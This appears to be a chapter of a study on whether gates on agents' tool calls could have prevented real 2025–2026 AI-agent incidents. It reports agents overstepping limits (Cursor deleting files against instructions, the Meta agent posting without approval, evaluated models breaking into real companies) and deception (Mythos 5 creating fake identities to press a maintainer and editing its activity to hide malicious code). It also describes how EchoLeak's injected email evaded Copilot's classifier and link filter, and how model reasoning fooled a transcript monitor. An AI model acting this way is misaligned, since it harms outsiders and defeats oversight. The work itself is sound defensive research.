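The clearest broken control in Yan's sample involved Git, a program that tracks versions of code and lets developers keep separate lines of work, called branches. A Gemini CLI user wrote rules to block the agent from deleting branches and running other dangerous commands, then checked the product's own list, which showed 14 deny rules as active. The agent still deleted a local branch twice.

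The user had good reason to trust the rules. According to Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*, the product automatically blocks a command that matches a deny rule. A contributor to the project reproduced the failure, so user error is unlikely. Yan concludes that the software loaded the rules but did not check them when the command ran, though Yan did not find the defect in the code.

Famous077 (2026), a developer who proposed a repair in *Fix(policy): fix commandPrefix matching by preserving spaces and hyphens in regex patterns*, reached a slightly different diagnosis, which was that the rules and the commands were formatted differently, so the software never matched them. The project closed the proposal automatically after two weeks, under a policy on outside contributions. The closure doesn't show that the fault remained, since Google's own developers could have fixed it separately.

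The case passes the first two tests for preventability. The command went through a point where the policy engine should have checked it, and the deletion was identifiable from the command's text. The case fails the third test because the gate was not in force. The harm was small because the user restored the branch from a remote copy, so the appropriate code is "limited by detection in time". If the work had existed only on the user's machine, the same deletion could have been permanent.

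A working deny rule would have stopped the command, but the case still counts against this gate. If we credited gates with what a repaired version would have blocked, every gate failure would count as evidence that gates work.

### A gate on paper and a gate in force

A gate can exist on paper, in a manual, settings page or company rule, without being in force. It would stop an incident only if it were switched on, covered the route the agent took, and were enforced, so that it received the damaging call and blocked it. In the demo mode, the gate was not switched on. Amazon's two-person approval apparently did not cover an agent using that engineer's role, and Gemini CLI's deny rules were not enforced.

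Adversa AI describes another failure of enforcement, in Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to let an agent plan without executing anything. In December 2025, a user told the agent in capital letters to run nothing. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then deleted about 70 files. A member of Cursor's team confirmed a critical bug in the mode. A catalogue based only on the user's settings would list this gate as switched on.

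Human approval also works only if the prompt shows what the command will do. In October 2025, the developer Mike Wolak lost every file he owned on a Linux system after approving a Claude Code command. Adversa AI reports that the permission system was running but did not detect beforehand that the command would affect far more than it appeared to. The gate held the command for his approval, but he lacked the information to refuse it.

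The effect on an estimate can be large even if each condition usually holds. For a harmful call that a gate was designed to block, the chance that it does so is

P(blocked) = P(on) × P(covers the route | on) × P(enforced | on and covers the route).

If each of the three factors were 90%, the gate would block about 73% of such calls. The 90% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these factors across deployed agents. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests of their reviewing models measure how often a reviewer misjudges a call it receives, which is a different source of error.

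Counting the four deletions at SaaStr, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club and in Yue's inbox as preventable assumes that all three factors equal 100%. That assumption is reasonable for estimating what a working gate could have prevented, but it overstates what a gate would have prevented if the same people had installed one. An estimate should give the two figures separately.

Yan recommends that products visibly record that a permission check ran at the point of action, and default to a safe response when it is unclear whether a control is in force. Users can also test a deny rule on something disposable, such as an empty branch, before relying on it. In the Gemini CLI case, that test would have exposed the fault, which did not show up in the list of active rules.

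## Harm without an obviously harmful call: a wrong answer at Meta and EchoLeak

In the deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS, a single command destroyed the data, and a check in the right place could have recognised it. Some harm occurs without such a command. In March 2026 an agent at Meta only posted an answer on a company forum, and a high-severity security incident followed. In June 2025 researchers published EchoLeak, an attack that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private data to an attacker by loading an image.

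### The forum post at Meta

A Meta engineer asked an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse a technical question another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw internal communications and an incident report. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could then access company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

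The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) adds that only the engineer was supposed to see the reply. Meta told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". The company has no evidence that anyone exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

Other accounts differ in ways that affect the coding. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* gives the date as March 18, when the press reported the incident, but it happened the week before. More seriously, *AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes an engineer who consulted the agent and received incorrect instructions. It omits the unapproved post, so anyone coding the case from it would find no action for a gate to hold.

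### What a gate could have held

A gate could have intercepted the post, because publishing on a forum is a tool call. A simple rule could hold every such call until the person who started the task approves it. The gate would not need to evaluate the answer, and it would rarely interrupt work, because such an agent mostly reads. The rule was plausibly known beforehand, since Summer Yue had asked her OpenClaw agent for the same kind of approval a month earlier.

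It is less clear that the engineer would have refused, since The Verge notes that they may have been planning to post the answer anyway. An approval prompt would have kept the advice off the forum if the engineer wanted it only for private use. But if they found it convincing, they could have approved the post or copied the text into the forum by hand, with the same result.

The gate could not have detected that the advice was wrong, because a correct answer would have used the same tool, gone to the same forum and also contained a few paragraphs of text. A reviewing model could read the answer, but to find the mistake it would need better information about Meta's systems than the agent had, and it might well consult the same documents.

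The employee took the step that exposed the data, so that step would not have passed through a gate on the agent's tool calls. Stopping it would have required a review of the employee's work or a limit on who can change access to sensitive data. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, similarly told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, that a footer identified it as a bot, and that "other checks" by the engineer who acted on the answer would have avoided the incident. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, drew a different lesson in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. He said that the agent had needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted its output.

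This case should be classified as "limited by detection in time" in a cautious count, because Meta closed the exposure within about two hours and nothing suggests that the engineer would have rejected the post. It could be classified as "prevented by a gate" in a more generous count. Either way, the entry should note that the gate would have controlled whether the post was published, not whether it was correct.

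### When a person carries out the advice

Amazon has described a similar failure. In March 2026, it reviewed outages of its online store and linked only one to AI. That outage involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A gate may not have had even an unapproved post to hold, since an engineer who asks a tool for advice wants an answer. Amazon responded by updating its internal guidance. Showing the wiki page's age beside the answer might also have helped, although age is not a reliable sign of whether a page is correct.

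*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosed events and separates those in which the agent acted from those in which a person acted on its output. The second group has 36 records, 31 of which involved real harm. Those 31 are about a sixth of the catalogue's 184 records with real harm.

In those 31 cases, a gate on tool calls could not have stopped the final step, though it might have stopped an earlier one, as at Meta. The proportion is not a rate for deployed agents. It depends on which events somebody chose to publicise, and the catalogue includes some autonomous machines that use no generative model. The boundary between the groups is also uncertain: the registry marks 113 records as debatable on the question of who or what acted. (The registry's authors work for a company that sells agent-security products.)

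### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching a user's emails and other work material. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft in January 2025 that an outsider could exploit this search with one email. Microsoft finished a fix in May, and Aim Labs published its report on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

The attacker writes an email about an ordinary subject, such as onboarding new staff, and includes instructions for Copilot. When the recipient later asks Copilot about that subject, Copilot finds the email and follows the instructions, as SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains. It collects sensitive information from the conversation and puts it in the web address of an image. When the application displays the answer, it loads the image automatically,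 and the request carries the information out. The victim doesn't have to open the email or click a link.

A check on outgoing traffic would have found a request for an image from a Microsoft Teams service. Copilot's content security policy, a list of places from which a page may load material, already allowed that service. The request followed a question the employee had really asked. The image's address contained the private information, but image addresses often contain long strings of characters, and a rule that checked only the destination would have approved the request.

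EchoLeak is evidence against the particular checks Microsoft had in place, because the attack got past all of them. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) list a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed links, and the content security policy. The classifier missed the email because its text appeared to address the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. The filter missed the link because the attacker wrote it in a different notation.

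A gate on tool calls might not have received the request, because the application fetched the image while displaying text. Kumar and colleagues still count such a fetch as an action by the agent, because no person makes a choice between the agent's output and the fetch. A ban on loading outside images would have closed this route, but that is a standing limit rather than a gate that checks each request.

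EchoLeak does not belong in the fraction of real incidents that gates could have prevented. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Kumar and colleagues code EchoLeak as demonstrated because nobody has documented harm to a customer. It still helps show what gates have to detect. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, had already seen related attacks on a dozen products. In 2026 Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw, since fixed, that could have let an outsider obtain information.

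### Reading the call and tracing the data

According to Willison, the danger arises when the same system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send information out. Each of these is normal for an office assistant.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to reply to a supplier's email with a delivery date. The supplier has planted a line in the email telling the assistant to add the highest price the company would pay. The harmless reply and the harmful one use the same tool and go to the same recipient, whom the employee chose, so only the body of the message differs. A rule could search the body for a phrase such as "maximum price", but the assistant could write "we could go up to 40,000" instead.

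Provenance tracking instead records where each piece of data came from. In this example, the delivery date came from an order schedule and the price from a confidential contract file. A policy can then forbid sending anything from the contract file to an outside address, however the assistant words it. The policy in *Tether* on uploading files copied from a server uses the same idea. Reddy and Gujral propose provenance-based access control as one of several defences against EchoLeak. In Copilot, it could have stopped private material from entering an outgoing address even though the destination was on the approved list.

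Labels are hard to keep accurate after a language model has processed the data. A model that has read both the schedule and the contract might use either in any sentence it writes, so a cautious tracker must label the whole reply as confidential, which blocks harmless replies too. The research system CaMeL reduces this problem by dividing the work between a planning model and a quarantined model that processes untrusted text. CaMeL also attaches permissions to individual values and checks their provenance before each call.

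Provenance tracking also can't show whether a statement is true. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (November 2026) described internal posts about Muse, Meta's consumer agent. One Meta employee, who used Muse for fishing weather and tides, received a message that added balances for two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the balances belonged to someone else. Sending a message to its own user is routine for such an agent. Provenance tracking could have caught the message if the balances came from another person's account, but not if Muse invented them, because there would have been no other person's data to trace.

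Records of tool calls often omit whether the user gave permission. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) applied fixed rules to recorded agent runs from three benchmarks. The rules found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. When the agents also had to record authorisations and other security-relevant facts as structured data, that rose to 79.8%, while false alarms increased only from 6.7% to 7.4%. These checks ran after the agents had acted, but a gate that reads the same tool-call fields before execution would lack the same information.

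### A replay of attacks on a simulated office

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, measured how far a gate can get by reading calls. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks in four simulated settings and plants an attacker's instructions in the material they read. Their gateway checks every proposed call against two rules, which they fixed before the test:

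- **Destination.** If a call has side effects, any recipient, bank account, web address or similar target must appear in the user's request or in the organisation's directory.
- **Intent.** A high-risk action, such as deleting something or changing a password, requires a matching word in the user's request.

The researchers tested the gateway without a live model. For each combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal, they submitted the calls that AgentDojo lists for reaching the goal, as if an agent had obeyed the attacker completely. They counted the attack as blocked if the gateway refused at least one of those calls. They also submitted the calls for each legitimate task.

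| Setting | Attacker goals blocked | Legitimate tasks unaffected | Pairs not replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 238 of 240 (99%) | 40 of 40 | 320 |
| Banking | 143 of 144 (99%) | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Slack | 63 of 84 (75%) | 16 of 21 | 21 |
| Travel | 79 of 120 (66%) | 20 of 20 | 20 |
| All | 523 of 588 (89%) | 91 of 97 | 361 |

The gateway did well where the attacker needed an unfamiliar destination, such as a stranger's bank account. In the travel setting, some attackers wanted the agent to create a calendar event or review a hotel, and neither action sends anything to an unfamiliar destination. In Slack, the gateway missed a phishing link sent to a real colleague, because the colleague was in the directory and only the message's content was malicious. Meta's forum post would have passed the destination rule for the same reason.

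The gateway also had the opposite problem of blocking legitimate tasks. In five Slack tasks, the user wanted to invite someone whose email address the agent had to read from a web page, so the address was in neither the request nor the directory. Allowing addresses from web pages would restore those tasks, but it would also allow addresses that an attacker had put on a web page.

The 89% leaves out 361 of the 949 pairs because they could not be replayed. AgentDojo has no reference calls for 340 of them, and the other 21 only visit a web address, which Ali and colleagues treat as having no side effect. The share the gateway blocked overall would be 55% if it had blocked none of the 361 and 93% if it had blocked them all. Excluding web visits also matters for attacks like EchoLeak, which got data out by fetching a web address.

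The 588 pairs cover only 25 attacker goals, because AgentDojo combines every goal with every user task in a setting. The 84 Slack pairs come from just four goals. The gateway missed 21 of those pairs, as it would if one goal succeeded with all 21 user tasks. Across all 588 pairs, three goals could account for nearly all 65 misses. A benchmark with a few more goals involving hotel reviews and fewer involving bank transfers would have given a noticeably lower figure.

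The 89% figure comes from constructed tests, so it does not measure the share of real attacks that such a gateway would stop. A live agent might ignore the planted instructions, or try another way to reach the same goal after being refused.

A stricter gate can catch more of the attacks that resemble normal work, but it can also block most legitimate requests. In a separate test on 2,000 synthetic requests, Ali and colleagues combined fixed rules with a risk score and varied the score at which the gate refused. At their chosen setting, it blocked 75% of hostile requests and 5% of legitimate ones. At the strictest setting, it blocked 99.9% of hostile requests and 90% of legitimate ones. The researchers wrote both the requests and the rules, and part of the score was random, so a gate could do better if it had information that separates the two kinds of request, such as the source of the data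 or the user's actual permission.

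## Model evaluations that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026 several models attacked computers that belonged to real organisations while being tested for hacking ability. Developers and government testers run these tests, usually before a model's release, to find out how dangerous it could be. Attacking computers is ordinary work in such tests, and the gateway that Ali and colleagues tested did worst when a harmful request resembled ordinary work.

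According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Within two weeks, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had reported their own incidents. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Anthropic and AISI have published enough detail about their cases to apply the three tests for preventability.

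### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve secret information, the flag. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access, and neither company knew. The prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

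| Model | What it did | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. | PyPI's own security systems removed the package within an hour. Anthropic found the run in July. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data and deleted an account. | Anthropic, in July |
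| An internal research model | Lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down, looked for others, and broke into a real company's system. It stopped after recognising the company. | Anthropic, in July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information. | Anthropic, in August, seven months after the event |

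In its reasoning, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed the organisers had included it in the exercise. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise, but a second misconfiguration had disabled the command to do so. It tried to give up seven more times.

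### The same action inside and outside the simulation

A gate could have received the models' tool calls, so the incidents seem to pass the interception test. The internal research model is a harder case because it reached the internet through machines it had permission to attack. A gate that checked only the first machine a command contacted would have classified the target as permitted.

The second test is harder to pass. During the exercise, Mythos 5 had read that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a package that did not yet exist on PyPI. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic considers it plausible that publishing a malicious package under that name was the intended solution. The upload would have been legitimate on a simulated copy of PyPI, but it went to the real PyPI, where it was an attack on people outside the exercise.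 The command could have been identical in both cases, so a gate that read only the action could not have told them apart.

A gate could have compared each destination with a list of the exercise's machines, but nobody had given the models such a list, and the people running the test believed no other machine was reachable. A network limit needs the same list but doesn't require evaluating individual calls. If it surrounds the whole exercise, including the target machines, it also stops traffic that an agent relays through a target. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

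The company also replayed three of the incidents through the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked unusually similar to a normal exercise, which the classifier is instructed to allow. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was denied again. Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped two of the three attacks.

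Those denials are weak evidence that a gate can separate real targets from simulated ones. Anthropic leaves auto mode out of hacking tests because it flags too much, and does the same with the classifiers that block hacking requests in its released models. The classifiers would have stopped all three runs, but they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. They also flagged many actions that came before any contact with the internet, so a gate like this would stop the hacking test itself along with any harm.

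Clearer instructions would have helped, though not reliably. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns had followed the reminder. Giving the internal model a working way to quit had a larger effect. When it was told that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it ended the task every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

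No gate was in force, so none failed the third test. In a cautious count, no case should therefore be coded "prevented by a gate", and all four entries should list network isolation as the limit that would have worked. Detection could have limited some of the harm. Mythos 5 reached the internet at its 30th action and published the package around its 1,400th, so an alert on the first outside connection would have left plenty of time to end the run. The internal model tested its connection more than 100 actions before it broke into anything. Both cases fit "limited by detection in time". Opus 4.7 began downloading users' email addresses about 25 actions after it found the real company, so "neither" is the safer code. "Neither" also suits the early Opus 4.6 case, which Anthropic has studied less closely.

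A generous count could include the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 cases among the incidents that gates could have prevented, because of the auto mode replay. However, hacking tests ordinarily left out such classifiers, so they would count as gates written after the incidents.

### AISI's open-internet test

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed it to download tools, and that the testers wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could do. The testers also disabled the developers' safeguards against hacking. They did not tell the agents to avoid acting on the open internet or deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no solution existed within the intended scope.

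Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

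The maintainer refused the code. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so the case is a near miss.

A gate would have had more evidence to act on here than in Anthropic's tests. The agents had internet access so they could fetch tools, and submitting code to a stranger's project under a false name is visibly different from downloading them. A rule that allowed downloads but held anything posted to an outside site would probably have caught the submission. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so this kind of restriction was already known, whether enforced by a gate or a standing limit.

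The maintainer's review was a gate, because the code could not enter the project without approval. But the gate belonged to the intended victim, and the agent had tried to manipulate the maintainer. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

More signs that its targets were real might not have stopped the agent. In Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident, such signs made Mythos 5 more likely to write that the internet might be real, but did not significantly change what it did. An explicit statement that the server was on the public internet always stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

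### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The cases that Anthropic disclosed on October 9 arose in tasks that did not call for hacking. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link shorteners to evade limits in a web-fetching tool. Some involved federal, state or local government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

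The best-documented case began on July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted a message claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's instructions prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general.

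The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. Anthropic notified the department on October 7, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The notification came 81 days after the tip was submitted, though press accounts put the delay at two months.

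This is another near miss. It passes the first two tests because submitting a form is a tool call, and a reviewing model could have recognised that a program had not seen anyone near a crime scene. But a gate built from Anthropic's own list of forbidden actions would have let the tip through, because the list had the same gap as the instructions. A rule against all form submissions would have blocked it. Since the designers had thought about side effects and still omitted forms, a cautious analyst should label that rule as written after the incident.

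In a separate case, a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission, as Mae Anderson (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*. A gate that held every submission would have prevented this. The link shorteners could get past a gate that checks addresses, because a shortened link hides its destination until something follows it.

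### Why the discoveries came late

Anthropic began searching its test runs for break-ins on July 23, only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It searched 141,006 runs and had identified three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. The evidence was already in stored transcripts. Anthropic and Irregular had believed that the exercises were sealed off, and Anthropic acknowledges that both could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Neither of the two victims it had reached by July 30 had noticed a break-in.

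That search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across them in August, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found the January incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that remained and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

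The searches let Anthropic notify the victims and gave it a reasonably complete count of its own serious cases. They did not limit the harm, since every run had ended long before anyone read the transcript. Without the searches, these incidents would probably not appear in any public record, and other developers may have similar cases in transcripts that nobody has searched.

Automated review can also fail by relying on the agent's explanations. Anthropic tested one of its monitors that read transcripts after the fact on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's investigators had a similar problem. In July they reported that the models had believed their targets were simulated, but in September they withdrew that claim as too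 strong.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23. It has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a pre-execution gate, a classifier that blocks a flagged action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic finds that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the break-ins. It built them after the break-ins, so this result does not show how well they would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

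AISI is adding finer network controls to its simulated networks, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved within its scope. It now requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default.

In October, Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". This would have stopped the false tip without a specific rule about forms. It also rules out tests that need live websites, and it doesn't cover employees' everyday use of Claude, where some of the October cases arose. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from an environment that its developers had sealed.

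## Twenty-two silent failures in one running agent system

Anthropic found its earliest break-in seven months late. Wei Wu, an independent researcher, has also studied late discovery, in detail and in a single agent system, a personal assistant that Wu runs. It is built on OpenClaw, the framework Summer Yue used for her email. Since March 2026 the assistant's scheduled jobs, now about 40, have collected papers and news, analysed stored notes and sent the results to the user through chat apps. Over eight weeks Wu wrote full postmortems (reports that trace a failure to its causes) of 22 failures, and published the study in June 2026.

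Wu calls a failure silent if its error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. Many of the 22 failures came from faults in ordinary scripts around the agent, so these failures would not count as agent incidents. The postmortems are still useful because they explain why the existing checks missed each fault.

The 22 cases are not a representative sample, because they come from one system and exclude faults that automated tests caught in time and faults that nobody has noticed yet. Wu classified the cases with Anthropic's model Claude, which had also helped build the system and write the postmortems and the paper. No independent person checked the classifications.

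### Five classes of failure

Wu sorted the failures by mechanism.

| Class | How the failure arises or stays hidden | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and platform quirks | Code that works in testing behaves differently on the machine where it runs | A quirk stopped a watchdog, a program that checks on other programs. It stayed down for seven days because nothing checked the watchdog. |
| Design-assumption mismatches | The code and its tests share the same wrong assumption | A script identified fields by line number. When the model left out a line, users received messages with a separator in place of the title. |
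| Error swallowing and dilution | Software discards an error or strips out its cause | For months, 67 automated checks ran empty code and therefore passed. |
| Chained hallucination and fabrication | A model turns an error into believable text | An error page became a report of a "platform crisis". |
| Operational omission and forensic blind spots | Someone skips a step, or a diagnostic tool cannot see the fault | Nobody scheduled a finished job. |

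Operational omissions and blind spots were the largest class, with 8 incidents, including those that went undetected longest. Wu found the 67 empty checks through sabotage validation, in which the operator deliberately breaks a rule to see whether its check fails. One new check didn't fail when it should have. The empty checks resemble the 14 deny rules that Gemini CLI listed as active but did not enforce.

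### The invented platform crisis

Every night, one of Wu's jobs looks for patterns across about 290 notes. It uses a model first to extract the main points from batches of notes, then to analyze all the results together.

One night the notes included a malformed character from a web page. The script crashed while writing a request containing it, so the model service received half a request and returned "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The script printed errors and results to the same output stream, and the next step stored the error messages as summaries. In the final request, the system asked the model to find themes in these error messages. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest.

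Wu made several repairs, the most important of which was a single operator that sends error messages to a separate stream. Wu did not need to repair the model, because it had carried out the request with the material it received.

A gate could have intercepted the digest when the system sent it, but only the content was wrong. The recipient, time and format were the usual ones. Wu later wrote a rule that checks finished messages for error codes and similar text. That rule would be a gate, but it was written after the failure, and it misses paraphrases that contain no literal error text. A cautious count should code the case as "limited by detection in time", because a reader who recognises the mistake can disregard the analysis before acting on it.

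Another fabricated message could have done more damage. The system had saved an automatic alert in the chat history as though the assistant had written it. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told them to give the computer's job scheduler access to the whole disk. As with the bad advice at Meta, the dangerous step would have been a human action rather than a tool call.

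### A job that never ran

In another case from *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (Wu, 2026), Wu's team of one person and one model wrote, tested, registered and deployed a new daily analysis, but nobody ran the last command, which adds the job to the machine's schedule. The job missed two runs at 22:30, and the user noticed after 48 hours. Three small bugs had hidden the omission. One let the program that edits the schedule report success even when the computer had rejected the change.

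This case fails the interception test because there was no harmful call to intercept. A monitor can't enforce the rule "every registered job eventually runs", just as it couldn't enforce the rule about an eventual backup in the clean-up example. A deadline would make the violation detectable, but a monitor that can only stop programs still couldn't start the job. If the case counts as an agent incident at all, it belongs under "limited by detection in time", because an alert at 22:45 would have cut the delay from two days to minutes.

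Wu's remedy was a program that compares the registered jobs with the real timetable and adds any that are missing. For the first week it could only raise alerts, and it found all 36 registered jobs in place. Once it could make changes, it caused three incidents by adding duplicate entries, so Wu made it preview changes by default instead of applying them. A gate could have held the duplicate entries for approval, but it could not have prevented the original omission.

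A failure in April shows why blocking is a poor remedy for missing messages, even when a gate has a call to block. Three jobs started without their usual settings, so the system replaced the user's phone number with a placeholder. Wu describes how WhatsApp notifications then failed for three days while all 692 tests passed. A gate with a list of approved recipients, like the one Ali and colleagues tested, could have refused to send to the placeholder, but the user would still have received nothing. The gate would have helped only if it had reported the refusal by another route.

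### A backup that failed for 60 days

The longest silent failure in the study was in backups to an external drive. They failed with a permission error for 60 days, during which Wu ruled out six explanations, including file ownership and a disconnected drive. The operating system's log finally showed that macOS was blocking the backups, because it does not let scheduled programs read the whole disk unless the owner permits it. The diagnostic tools had run under the same restriction. When macOS denied them access, they returned nothing, and Wu's system recorded the empty results as normal.

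A protective control caused this problem. The macOS restriction is a standing limit, but a gate that blocks a legitimate call without telling anyone could do the same harm, as Codex did when it refused deletions that its user had authorised. An extra gate on the agent would not have helped with the backup, but a nightly test that restored a file would have exposed the fault on the first day. A missing backup does no damage until somebody needs it, so this is closer to a near miss than to an incident.

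### The note that silenced the assistant

A gate would have had a much better chance of preventing a 13-hour outage that began when the agent saved a note. After handling an alert, the agent wrote "task complete" in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. The model treated this as an ordinary filename, but OpenClaw reserved the file for a periodic check in which the agent looks for anything that needs attention. Any text in the file activated instructions to reply `HEARTBEAT_OK` if nothing needed attention.

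The model then gave that reply to every message from the user. OpenClaw treats the reply as an internal acknowledgment and, according to its *Heartbeat* documentation, drops a message containing nothing else. The user received no answers for 13 hours, although every component worked as designed.

The write passes the interception test because it was a tool call that went through Wu's proxy, the program between the agent and its tools. It also passes the information test if the gate has a list of reserved files, since the call names the file. No gate covered the file at the time, but Wu has since added one that intercepts any attempt by the model to write there and saves a harmless placeholder instead.

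An approval prompt might not have worked as well, because a user who didn't know the file's special role would have had little reason to refuse a request to write "task complete" in it. OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template* documented that role, but it also included instructions for adding tasks to the file, so a rule against every write would have blocked some legitimate ones in other people's systems.

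The case counts as "prevented by a gate", but the gate is labelled as written after the failure. A careful operator could have written the rule earlier from the documentation, but ordinary good practice did not clearly call for it. A simple alert for repeated empty replies could also have shortened the outage.

OpenClaw later moved the checklist from a file in the agent's workspace to a database. Its documentation from July 2026 still described the file. In the current version, the agent can edit the checklist with a dedicated command, but it can't do so by accident when it saves a note.

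### The same fifteen incidents before and after repair

Midway through the study, Wu compared the first 15 incidents with the system's governance audit. The audit is a set of automated checks that run daily and whenever the code changes, looking for violations of written rules in files, settings and code. For each incident, Wu asked whether the audit as it existed before the incident could have caught the fault, why it hadn't, and whether the checks added since would block a recurrence.

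The existing checks would have fully caught none of the 15 and given a partial warning in 2. After the repairs, 13 of the 15 (87%) had a check that Wu judged at least half effective at blocking a recurrence. In 12 of the 15, the audit had missed the fault because nobody had considered that kind of problem.

These results do not measure pre-execution gates, because the audit examines the state of the system at intervals and doesn't decide whether an agent's next action may run. The PyPI page for the published version of Wu's software, *openclaw-ontology-engine*, lists gates on requests, but by default they run in "shadow mode", recording their decisions without blocking anything.

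The zero is also weak evidence of how often audits work in general, because faults that the checks caught early never became silent failures and so could not enter the sample. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18% at the 95% confidence level.

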